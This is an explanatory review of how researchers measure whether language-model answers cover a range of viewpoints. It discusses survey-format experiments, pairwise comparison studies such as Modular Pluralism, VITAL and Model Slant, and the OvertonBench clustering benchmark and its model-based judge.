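*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from a model. Ten models received descriptions of real survey respondents and predicted each person's answers, making about 32 million predictions in all. Three methods read token probabilities. Three restricted the output, for example by allowing only valid options. In the last two, the model answered freely and then assigned its own text to the options.

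Methods based on token probabilities did worst overall. Restricted output, which forces the model to choose a valid option, was best at predicting individuals' answers in most surveys, and open answers were close behind. In the 2017 German election survey, restricted output raised the F1 score by 0.242 over the usual first-token method, and answering freely before classifying raised it by 0.215. Having the model state a probability for every option generally worked well for estimating the spread of answers within a group, as Meister and colleagues had found.

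The results differed between surveys. Three of the four asked only how people had voted. The fourth, from Pew, asked Americans seven questions about social and cultural change, and there the methods in which the model wrote text first did better at predicting individuals. Restricted output with reasoning gained 0.052 over the first-token method, and open answers gained 0.037. Simply forcing an option gained 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Open answers were also the most stable when Ahnert and colleagues changed the format or order of the options. For the largest models, open answers had an agreement of 0.76 on a kappa scale, compared with 0.74 for forced options and 0.27 for first-token probabilities.

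Ahnert and colleagues state that they aim to simulate people, not evaluate the model, so their ranking doesn't show which method best reveals the answers users get from a chatbot.

### Asking people with and without options

Survey researchers compared questions with and without answer options long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked two comparable samples of Americans what they would most prefer in a job. One sample chose from a card with five options, and the other answered in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Increase in Early Voting* describes a similar experiment after the 2008 US presidential election. Pew asked two samples of voters which issue had mattered most to their vote, and read a list of five issues to only one of them.

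| Question | Answer | With options | In own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Job | Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Job | Anything not on the list | about 1% | nearly 60% |
| Vote | The economy | 58% | 35% |
| Vote | Energy policy | 6% | under 0.5% |
| Vote | Anything not on the list | 8% | 43% |

In both experiments, the list led people to choose answers that few volunteered without it. Respondents to Pew's closed question could name an issue that was not on the list, but only 8 percent did, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. Without the list, 7 percent of voters named moral values, abortion or gay marriage, and another 7 percent named taxes, socialism or the distribution of income. A reference set made up of the five listed issues would have omitted the answers of 43 percent of the voters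 who answered freely.

The list also changed the differences between groups. With options, 68 percent of Obama voters and 46 percent of McCain voters chose the economy, a gap of 22 points. Without options, 50 and 18 percent named it, a gap of 32 points. In the job experiment, by contrast, the gap was larger with the list. According to Kalton and Schuman, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they saw the list, but there was no such difference in the open answers.

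Schuman and Presser thought these lists were bad, so they wrote new options based on what people had said in their own words. The new list still covered only 58 percent of the open answers.

A better defence of closed questions is that open answers don't measure only a person's opinion either. They also depend on how articulate the person is and what comes to mind in the few seconds before they answer. A voter who cares about energy policy may forget to mention it unless a list reminds them. Someone then has to sort the answers into categories. Pew's analysts, for example, decided that "taxes", "socialism" and "distribution of income" were one concern, not three. Kathy Frankovic, director of surveys at CBS News, complained that some open answers are too idiosyncratic to categorise easily.

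Schuman and Presser write, in a passage quoted by the publisher Rosenfeld Media, that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", but that abandoning open questions would be a serious mistake. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence from the same experiments that well-made closed questions sometimes classify respondents more accurately. The experiments show that the format affects answers, and by how much, but they can't establish which format is right, because nobody has an independent record of what the respondents thought.

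### Which lessons carry over to models

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that researchers who use models to simulate people should let the models answer in free text much more often. Of the 53 simulation studies they reviewed, only 11 had any open-text component and 4 relied mainly on it. They list eight benefits of open questions in surveys of people and suggest a counterpart for each in models. It is a position paper without experiments, so these counterparts are proposals, and some are more convincing than others.

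The strongest reason to use open questions is that they can bring up a view the researcher did not think of, whether a person or a model is answering. They also avoid steering the respondent towards the researcher's categories, and the Political Compass experiments suggest that this matters at least as much for models as for people. The prompt can still steer a model, though, since small changes to it reversed some of the free-text answers.

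Survey designers use open questions partly to keep respondents engaged, but this reason does not apply to models, which, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, have no motivation to lose. People who answer in their own words also differ from one another, and Ma and colleagues hope that simulated people will too. This is doubtful. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that on more than half the items in an opinion benchmark, a model playing the same person gave the same answer every time, so free text may vary the phrasing without adding any views.

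The case for closed questions also changes with chatbots. They rarely struggle to put an answer into words, so inarticulate respondents are mostly no longer a concern. But a model may still leave out a view that it would readily explain if someone named it. Such omissions are a flaw of open questions in a poll of voters, but they are what a researcher wants to measure when testing what a chatbot's users get to read, because a user who has never heard of a view can't ask about it.

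The coding problem applies fully here. Ma and colleagues point out that few surveys have open answers from people to compare with a model's, and that standard measures of word overlap compare them poorly. Coverage scoring relies on a matcher to decide which opinions an answer expresses. If the matcher is a language model, it must itself answer a closed yes-or-no question about whether the answer expresses a given opinion. A matcher biased towards yes would credit the answer with views it never expressed, and coverage would come out too high.

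## Choosing between two answers: Modular Pluralism, VITAL and Model Slant

Pairwise comparison is a convenient test of Overton pluralism because judges do not need a list of opinions to check the answers against. However, it works only if judges prefer answers that cover more views. Two studies can be used to check this because they scored the same systems by comparison and by coverage.

### The same systems scored twice

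In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried to widen the range of viewpoints in a large model's answers by adding six small models, each trained on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news or social media. The small models each comment on a situation, and the large model combines their comments into one answer. They compared this system with three simpler methods. The plain method used the large model alone. The prompted method also told it to reflect "diverse values and perspectives". The single-comment method gave it a comment from one small model, which it selected as the most suitable.

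For coverage, the reference set came from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations and the values that bear on them. One situation is "taking down 4chan", an internet forum, and one of its values is free speech. The collection also explains how each value relates to the situation. The matcher is an entailment model, a program that decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It checks each sentence of the answer against the explanation, and the answer gets credit for the value if "supports" is the most probable label for at least one sentence. For a situation with values $V$, where $e_v$ is the explanation of value $v$ and $s_i$ is a sentence of the answer:

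$$\text{Value coverage}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\max_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\text{ supports }e_v]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if any sentence supports the explanation and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues averaged the result over 3,132 situations.

Values are coarser units than atomic opinions. One person may refuse a vaccine to protect their health and another may accept it for the same reason, so a list of values that includes "health" does not distinguish their opinions.

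Modular Pluralism covered more values than the best simpler method when Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT were the large models. The relative gains were 27.8 percent for one model and 50.3 percent for the other, but the scores were low. For Llama 2 13B, coverage was 17 percent with the plain method and 29 percent with Modular Pluralism.

For the pairwise test, five people judged 100 pairs of ChatGPT answers, and GPT-4 judged 600. The judges picked the answer that better reflected pluralistic values or called it a tie. The human judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47). Modular Pluralism beat all three simpler methods. The prompted method came closest, but Modular Pluralism's win rate was 45.8 percent higher with human judges and 16.5 percent higher with GPT-4.

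*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests on health questions, such as whether to refuse vaccination or donate a kidney. Its 1,649 situations for Overton pluralism have about seven values each. This time, the prompted method had higher coverage than Modular Pluralism for the feedback-tuned versions of all eight models, and the plain method did for seven. The judges, who compared ChatGPT answers to 100 questions, also preferred both methods to Modular Pluralism, the prompted one more strongly.

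The table gives the coverage results for ChatGPT. The general figures come from a second entailment model, which Feng and colleagues used as a check.

| Method | Coverage, general situations | Coverage, health situations | Sentences per health answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.7% | 26.7% | 9.2 |
| Prompted | 16.7% | 32.2% | 11.6 |
| Single comment | 27.3% | 18.8% | 7.2 |
| Modular Pluralism | 54.9% | 18.1% | 5.2 |

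In both studies, the judges' top method also had the highest coverage score, but the rest of the two rankings did not always match. On general situations, the prompted method came second with the judges but last when scored with the second entailment model. Feng and colleagues noticed that prompted answers often followed a rigid template of "on one hand" and "on the other". A judge may take that wording as a sign of pluralism even when the answer covers few values.

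The agreement on health questions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods with the most coverage wrote the longest answers. Each extra sentence gives the matcher another chance to find a value. Shetty and colleagues point out that a summary can lose credit for arguments when it packs several into one sentence. Modular Pluralism covered the most per sentence, at 3.5 percentage points against 2.8 for the prompted method. That comparison favors short answers, since later sentences tend to repeat earlier points, but it shows how much length matters. GPT-4 may also have favored longer answers, since human judges gave Modular Pluralism more wins against the prompted method than GPT-4 did.

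The absolute coverage figures are even less reliable than the rankings. On general situations, Modular Pluralism with ChatGPT scored 29 percent coverage with Feng and colleagues' main entailment model and 55 percent with the second.

Coverage can still help explain why a system fails. In Shetty and colleagues' tests, it revealed two problems that a list of wins and losses would not have shown. They scored the six small models' comments before the large model summarised them. Together the comments covered 47.8 percent of the values, compared with 18.1 percent in ChatGPT's final answers, so much of the content was lost in the summary. In other cases, the comments themselves left values out. No small model mentioned autonomy or religious belief when asked about donating one's only kidney.

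Researchers still use the two tests together. *VISPA* (2026) describes a newer method for pluralistic answers and reports both entailment coverage and which answers two human annotators and GPT-4 chose.

### Model Slant: asking which way an answer leans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used comparisons to measure political slant. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then saw anonymised answers in pairs and made 180,126 evaluations of their slant, or 18 per person.

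The researchers combined these judgments by topic, model and company. The simplest such score is the share of raters who think an answer favours Republicans minus the share who think it favours Democrats. If 20 raters in 100 see a Republican slant, 50 see a Democratic one and 30 see none, the answer scores −0.30. Unlike a plain vote for the better answer, this score has a fixed neutral point at zero, so researchers can test whether a model leans at all, as well as whether it leans more than another model.

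*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which had the least. Models from Google and DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Respondents from both parties saw the second-strongest left-wing slant in models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which promotes them as unbiased.

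One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents thought it leaned left. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that there was no consensus. Respondents found neutral answers like this less biased and better, and said they would be more likely to use the model.

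These are perceptions, and Hall acknowledges that an answer people find neutral may be factually wrong. Neutrality also differs from breadth. An answer can seem neutral because it sets out ten views, sets out two opposing ones, or hardly commits to anything. OvertonBench, covered in the next section, allows a direct comparison of slant with coverage.

### Why a win rate has no full mark

To turn many pairwise votes into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena, a website where users choose between answers from two chatbots, ranks models this way. Each model or answer $i$ gets a score $s_i$, and the chance that it beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

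$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

If answer X beats answer Y in 60 percent of votes, their scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. Scores of 0.41 and 0 fit the votes perfectly, but so do 100.41 and 100. The votes don't determine where the scale starts, and no score on it means full coverage.

Suppose there are ten reasonable views on a question. Three answers cover one, two and three of them, and another three cover eight, nine and ten. A judge who always picks the broader of two answers will produce the same results in both groups, even though the first group's winner omits seven views and the second group's winner omits none.

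The size of a gap in Bradley–Terry scores can also mislead, because it reflects how consistently judges prefer one answer, not how many more views that answer covers. A judge who counts perfectly will always choose an answer with five views, whether the other answer has four views or one.

### Sixty to forty

Pooled votes also don't show what kind of disagreement produced them. Suppose answer X recommends closing the city centre to cars and answer Y recommends keeping it open. The residents of three towns vote on which answer is better, and nobody may abstain.

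In the first town, 60 percent of people firmly prefer X and 40 percent firmly prefer Y. In the second, everyone leans slightly towards X and picks it with a probability of 0.6 on any given day. In the third, 20 percent firmly prefer X, while the other 80 percent think the answers are equally good and toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers pick X, which brings the total for X to 60 percent.

| Town | Votes for X | People who switch if asked twice | "Neither" votes, if allowed |
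|---|---|---|---|
| Firm split | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared leaning with noise | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent | 60% | 40% | 80% |

The Bradley–Terry model gives X a lead of 0.41 in every town, even though a good answer would differ between towns. In the firmly split town, an answer that presents only X's position leaves out what two people in five believe, while the noisy town has no group of Y supporters to leave out.

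In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved the general result that anonymous forced choices reveal how far a population leans overall, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people have no preference. Towns like these produce identical data however many votes are collected.

Two changes to the test would tell the towns apart. The first is to ask the same people again. In the noisy town, a person switches between X and Y, in either order, with a probability of $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$, whereas nobody in the firmly split town switches. The second is to let people answer "neither", which reveals the indifferent majority in the third town. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on simulated data, and they assume that a person's two answers are independent once that person's underlying view is fixed. Real raters may remember their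 first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm preferences.

Forced choices also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. If the 60 percent in the first town cared only a little and the 40 percent cared a lot, the vote would be the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly argues that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average value people place on an answer. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train models on such comparisons, instead follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

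### When people accept more than one answer

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when raters do not have to choose between answers. Twenty Malaysians judged AI-written answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. They could accept all three answers or none.

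On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers had the approval of two or more raters. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. Chua and colleagues give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, can be acceptable.

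Choosing a single winner also changed which answers looked popular. The answers in position A won 57 prompts, those in B won 36 and those in C won 14. But majorities accepted C on 73 prompts, nearly as many as A (79) and B (80). Some of A's lead may come from tie-breaking, because 44 prompts had no unique winner and a rule that gives ties to the first answer in the list would favour A.

The 79 percent figure can't show that people accepted different answers because they had different cultural or political outlooks. Raters accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw, and if they had done so at random, independently for each answer, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence that outlooks mattered, though Chua and colleagues present only selected examples. The experiment does establish that people often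 find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would not have recorded. It does not show that the accepted answers express different opinions, since two acceptable answers can make the same points.

### Ratings from 25 people

Ratings avoid the forced choice, because a person can give two answers the same mark. But with the usual handful of raters per answer, it is hard to tell a split in opinion from one unusual rater. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings for each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. They used 50 open-ended prompts with 15 answers each, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also collected 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers, ten pairs per prompt, for a total of 12,500. People often disagreed, and some pairs had almost equal support for every option on the preference scale.

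Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human rating with scores from three kind of model. They used 56 language models, scoring each answer by how predictable its text was to the model, six reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, and four language models acting as judges. All three kinds followed the human averages less closely on the answers that divided raters most and on answers of similar quality. This could matter a lot in training, because if people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one much higher, training will push the language model towards that one.

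Part of the drop is probably statistical. When answers have nearly the same average rating, models have little variation to track, and small errors in the average matter more. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the raters disagree widely. The lower correlations do show that the models' scores are a poor guide to average human opinion on contested answers, but they do not by themselves prove that the models are worse judges of those answers.

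Even a perfect match with the average rating would not show pluralism, because a mean can hide a dissatisfied minority, as it did in the city-centre example. The 25 separate ratings can reveal such a minority, but the average that Jiang and colleagues used as the models' target cannot. Most of their prompts were also requests for creative writing and ideas, so raters often disagreed about taste rather than politics or morals. The better-known claim of *Artificial Hivemind*, that different models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, is now disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge three of the paper's results, but not its comparison with human ratings.

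### What comparisons are good for

Despite these limits, comparisons have advantages. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is fairer than to list every reasonable opinion on gun laws, or to decide whether a paragraph is worth a 3 or a 4. Researchers also need no reference set of opinions, so they can test a new topic without first surveying people and sorting their views, and they avoid the errors that an incomplete set would cause.

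Comparisons can also capture differences in tone and fairness. Suppose one answer about the city centre says that shopkeepers fear losing customers who drive, and another says that shopkeepers are whining about lost customers as usual. A matcher would count the shopkeepers' view as present in both. A person comparing the two will notice that only one takes the view seriously. Respondents in the Model Slant study preferred answers that acknowledged uncertainty and gave each side strong arguments, qualities that a count of opinions can easily miss.

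When people are the judges, comparing two answers requires new votes for each new model, while researchers can reuse a reference set. Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his were too expensive to run regularly, and that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace such surveys.

It is also often unclear which qualities made an answer win. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Much of the disagreement came from judges weighting the qualities differently.

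This suggests asking narrower questions. The question "Which answer better reflects pluralistic values?" combines breadth, fairness and tone, which judges may weigh differently. Researchers could ask separately which answer includes more views and which treats them more fairly. They would first need to check that judges agree on those points, because agreement varied widely between attributes. Among judges who had picked different winners, agreement was 91.5 percent for harmfulness but 64.2 percent for factual accuracy.

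## OvertonBench: asking people whether an answer represents them

In OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ask people whether an answer represents their own view. This is easier than comparing two answers for pluralism, which requires a judge to keep every reasonable view in mind. The team had first tried to match answers to views with an entailment model, as Feng and colleagues did, but turned to people because the model failed on longer texts and on sentences that made several claims.

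The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of the 60 questions were political ones from Model Slant. The other 45 came from PRISM, a dataset of questions that people from many countries asked chatbots, and covered subjects such as family, work and religion. "Is piracy theft?" and "Do you believe in God?" are typical. The researchers left out Model Slant questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot study agreed, and PRISM questions that seemed too narrow to divide people. The scores therefore apply only to questions that people disagree about.

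Each participant got three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read answers from eight models in random order and rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements that other participants had written. The study produced 28,992 ratings from about 60 people per question.

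### From votes to a score

OvertonBench derives its list of viewpoints from people's votes. This approach comes from Polis, an open-source web application for collecting public opinion, which Taiwan used when it debated how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then puts people with similar rows in the same opinion group, so they don't have to label themselves and no language model has to interpret their writing.

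The grouping method is a form of *k*-means. The program places *k* centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. To choose the number of groups, it uses the silhouette score. If $a$ is a person's average distance to the other members of their group and $b$ is their average distance to the members of the nearest other group, then

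$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the person clearly belongs in the group, and a score near 0 means they are on the border between two groups. The average in OvertonBench is 0.38, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues call moderate separation.

OvertonBench uses a modified version of the Polis method. Polis looks for two to five groups and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. OvertonBench allows up to 20 groups, and some of its settings allow a group of one. For each question, the program tried 54 combinations of settings, five times each, and kept the grouping with the highest silhouette score.

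A viewpoint counts as covered if the people in its cluster give the answer a mean rating of at least 4. With $K$ clusters, where cluster $j$ has $n_j$ members and a mean rating of $\bar r_j$:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\bar r_j\ge 4],\qquad \text{Weighted coverage}=\frac{\sum_j n_j\,\mathbf{1}[\bar r_j\ge 4]}{\sum_j n_j}$$

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. The formal definition requires only that a majority of a view's holders feel represented, but the mean rating is a stricter test. If three members of a cluster rate an answer 5 and two rate it 1, the majority feel fully represented, but the mean is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as missing.

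Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the score with a question about whether the government should tighten gun control or protect gun rights. The participants formed six clusters. An answer would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66 if it represented only two of them: people who want stricter laws to reduce violence (about 61 percent of participants) and people who want some regulation but support the right to own guns (about 5 percent). OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores on this question, and the other seven models scored 0.

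Two answers with the same coverage can represent very different numbers of people. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' example about carbon emissions, 49 people wanted strict rules, 3 wanted rules that took the economy into account and 8 wanted no regulation. The answer from o4-mini argued for strict rules and represented only the 49. Llama 4 Maverick's answer recommended a balanced approach and represented only the 3. Both answers have a coverage of 0.33, but weighted coverage is 0.82 for o4-mini's answer and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick's.

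### What the eight models scored

The table shows Poole-Dayan and colleagues' adjusted scores, which come from a regression that accounts for some questions being harder than others.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
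| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The typical answer represented about four in ten of the viewpoints. The differences between models were small, and most could be due to chance. On the unweighted score for all 60 questions, only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average (p = 0.016), and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing eight models. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, but its lead over the average was not significant (p = 0.18).

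The ranking also depends on the type of question. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last. On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. The overall order therefore depends on the mix of 45 PRISM questions and 15 political ones. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would come first with about 0.38, and DeepSeek V3 would be in the middle with about 0.36.

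In an earlier workshop version of the study, a different model, o4-mini, scored highest. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used 100 participants and the 30 Model Slant questions. That version had no voting, so it grouped people by which of three preset stances they chose (liberal, conservative or neutral).

One useful baseline is an imaginary answer that represents only the largest cluster on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that almost none of the models beat it on the full benchmark. It is hard to beat on the weighted score because one cluster often contains most of the participants. On gun control, for example, it would get 0.61. Representing a single viewpoint adds much less to the unweighted score. An answer that represented exactly one cluster on each of the 15 political questions would average only 0.14, and all eight models did better.

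The second reference point pools the models' answers and counts a viewpoint as covered when at least one of the eight answers represents it. Coverage rises to 0.687, so on average about three in ten viewpoints had no answer that represented them. Weighted coverage rises to 0.768.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues use the pooled figure to suggest what a combination of existing systems could achieve, but no participant rated a combined answer. Someone who gave 5 to an answer that argued for their side might give only 3 to a longer one that also argued for the other side. The pooled figure also gives each cluster eight chances to reach the threshold, which makes small clusters more likely to pass by chance. For similar reasons, nobody knows whether a score of 1.0 is possible, and the fully pluralistic answer in the carbon-emissions example is hypothetical.

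### How many people hold each viewpoint?

With about 60 people per question, some clusters must be tiny when there are many of them. The political questions have 9.6 clusters on average, but the question about defunding the police has 17, the one about free speech 16, and the one about firing government workers 19.

Some of these clusters contain only one person, as the published scores show. On the question about firing government workers, DeepSeek R1's answer represented 7 of the 19 clusters, which together held 47 of the 59 people (a weighted coverage of 0.797). That leaves 12 people for the other 12 clusters, or one person in each.

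This can make the unweighted score misleading. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick both had a coverage of 0.50. The four clusters represented by Llama's answer contained 51 of the 59 participants, while the four represented by Claude's answer contained only four people in total.

When a cluster has one member, its coverage depends on whether that person chose a 3 or a 4. On the question about government workers, that choice changes the score by 1/19, as much as covering the largest cluster does. The simplified carbon-emissions example leaves out one of the four clusters in the full results, and the percentages imply that this cluster was also a single person. Including that person lowers both models' coverage from 0.33 to 0.25.

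A cluster of one person also probably doesn't belong in the Overton window. One person in 60 is weak evidence of broad support, nor does OvertonBench check whether the view is reasonable given the evidence. A minimum cluster size would exclude these clusters, but it would also remove some real minority views. The sample is already too small to find many minority views. A view held by 1 percent of Americans has a 55 percent chance of not appearing among 60 people.

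The boundaries between clusters are uncertain too, because most people voted on only a fraction of the statements. If two people each vote on ten statements picked at random from 60, they will have fewer than two in common on average, so the program has very little information about whether they agree. People who voted on more than ten statements are easier to place in a cluster.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite votes within and between clusters as strong evidence that the clusters are distinct viewpoints. In clusters with more than one member, people approved of 85 percent of fellow members' statements, while they approved of 49 percent of statements from other clusters and disapproved of 38 percent. But the program formed the clusters from those same votes, so a gap was almost guaranteed. A better test would set some votes aside before clustering and then check whether the clusters predict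 them.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with thresholds of 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 to check whether the results depend on the threshold of 4. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Over all 60 questions, the typical value for the unweighted score was 0.64, meaning that about 5 of the 28 pairs of models switched places. The top three models stayed the same. Rankings within each question set were more stable, with values from 0.84 to 0.93.

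These results are reassuring about large clusters but can't test the smallest ones. Ratings are whole numbers, so a cluster of one passes with a 4 and fails with a 3 at every threshold from 3.6 to 4.0. A cluster of two also gets the same result at each of these thresholds, because its mean can only be a whole or half number. The analysis doesn't include a threshold above 4 or one as low as 3.5, at which a pair who gave a 3 and a 4 would pass.

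Weighted coverage reduces the influence of tiny clusters, since one person then counts for about a sixtieth of the score, but it also makes the score depend mostly on the largest cluster. Reporting both scores with the cluster sizes is much more informative than reporting either score alone, and the paper's appendix makes this possible for the political questions.

### Mentioning a view and representing the people who hold it

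Seven models scored zero on gun control because no cluster gave any of their answers a mean rating as high as 4. Those answers may still have mentioned some of the six viewpoints. An answer that set out the case for stricter laws and then the case against them might express most of the reference set and still get a 3 from nearly everyone.

In the city-centre example, a matcher credits an answer with the shopkeepers' view even if the answer mocks them, but a shopkeeper might rate that answer a 2. An answer that recommends closing the centre "gradually" without mentioning buses would get no credit for the view that buses should improve first, but someone who holds that view might still give it a 4.

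People who hold a view can tell whether an answer states it accurately, gives it enough space and treats it seriously. Early in the project, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wanted to measure such features separately, including the order and length of the views and whether the answer presented them as fact or speculation. A rating of representation may reflect all of these features, but it doesn't show which one affected the score.

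The rating may also reflect agreement. A person who reads an answer that argues only for their own position has good reason to give it a 5. In the carbon-emissions example, o4-mini represented 49 people by taking their side, which doesn't fit what Sorensen and colleagues mean by Overton pluralism. The score is still lower when other clusters feel left out, but a one-sided answer can score higher than a balanced one that satisfies nobody. Poole-Dayan and colleagues plan to study what makes people feel represented and how wordiness and hedging affect this.

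OvertonScore has no equivalent of precision either. Including an unreasonable view doesn't lower an answer's score unless it puts off the raters. Measuring precision would require a separate check of the answer's individual points.

Using both methods on the same answers could separate mention from representation. If a matcher finds a view but people who hold it rate the answer low, the answer probably treats that view badly or too briefly. If the matcher doesn't find the view, the answer needs more content.

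### Predicting the ratings with a model

Testing a new model on all 60 questions in the same way would take about 3,600 new human ratings, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings for the 15 political questions. To predict one person's rating of an answer, Gemini used what the person had written and their ratings of the other seven answers to the same question. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other seven ratings, without using any text, gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate.

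Most of the useful information seems to come from those other ratings. In a pilot test on 250 ratings, Gemini's error was 1.05 with only the person's written view, 0.59 with only the other ratings, and 0.64 with both. The judge may therefore be predicting how generous a rater is more than working out whether an answer expresses an opinion. That can still help with a new model on the old questions, but people would first need to rate some answers to any new question.

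*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested general-purpose language models without such example ratings. In that study, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated an AI-written summary of other people's opinions on the same question. When the models received the same opinions and summaries, their ratings of representativeness correlated with the human ones at only about 0.30 to 0.35. A small model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did better, with a correlation of about 0.48 averaged over four qualities. The texts were summaries rather than chatbot answers, but judging whether they represent a person is a similar task.

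The most prominent evidence for OvertonBench's judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores. A value of 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated, so 0.88 sounds excellent. But the test replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time. The other seven models kept their human scores, and therefore their order. If the judge's score moves one of the eight models by $k$ places, each of the $k$ models it passes moves by one place, and the rank correlation is

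$$\rho=1-\frac{k^2+k}{84}$$

The clearest example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh by people's ratings but second when the judge's score is used. Even with an error that large, the correlation is 1 − 30/84, or 0.64. If the judge had placed each model at random, one at a time, with the others kept in their human order, the average correlation would have been about 0.84, only slightly below the reported 0.88.

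A developer comparing several new models would have only the judge's scores for them. The relevant test therefore compares the complete list of human scores with the complete list of predicted scores.

| Model | Human score | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
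| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

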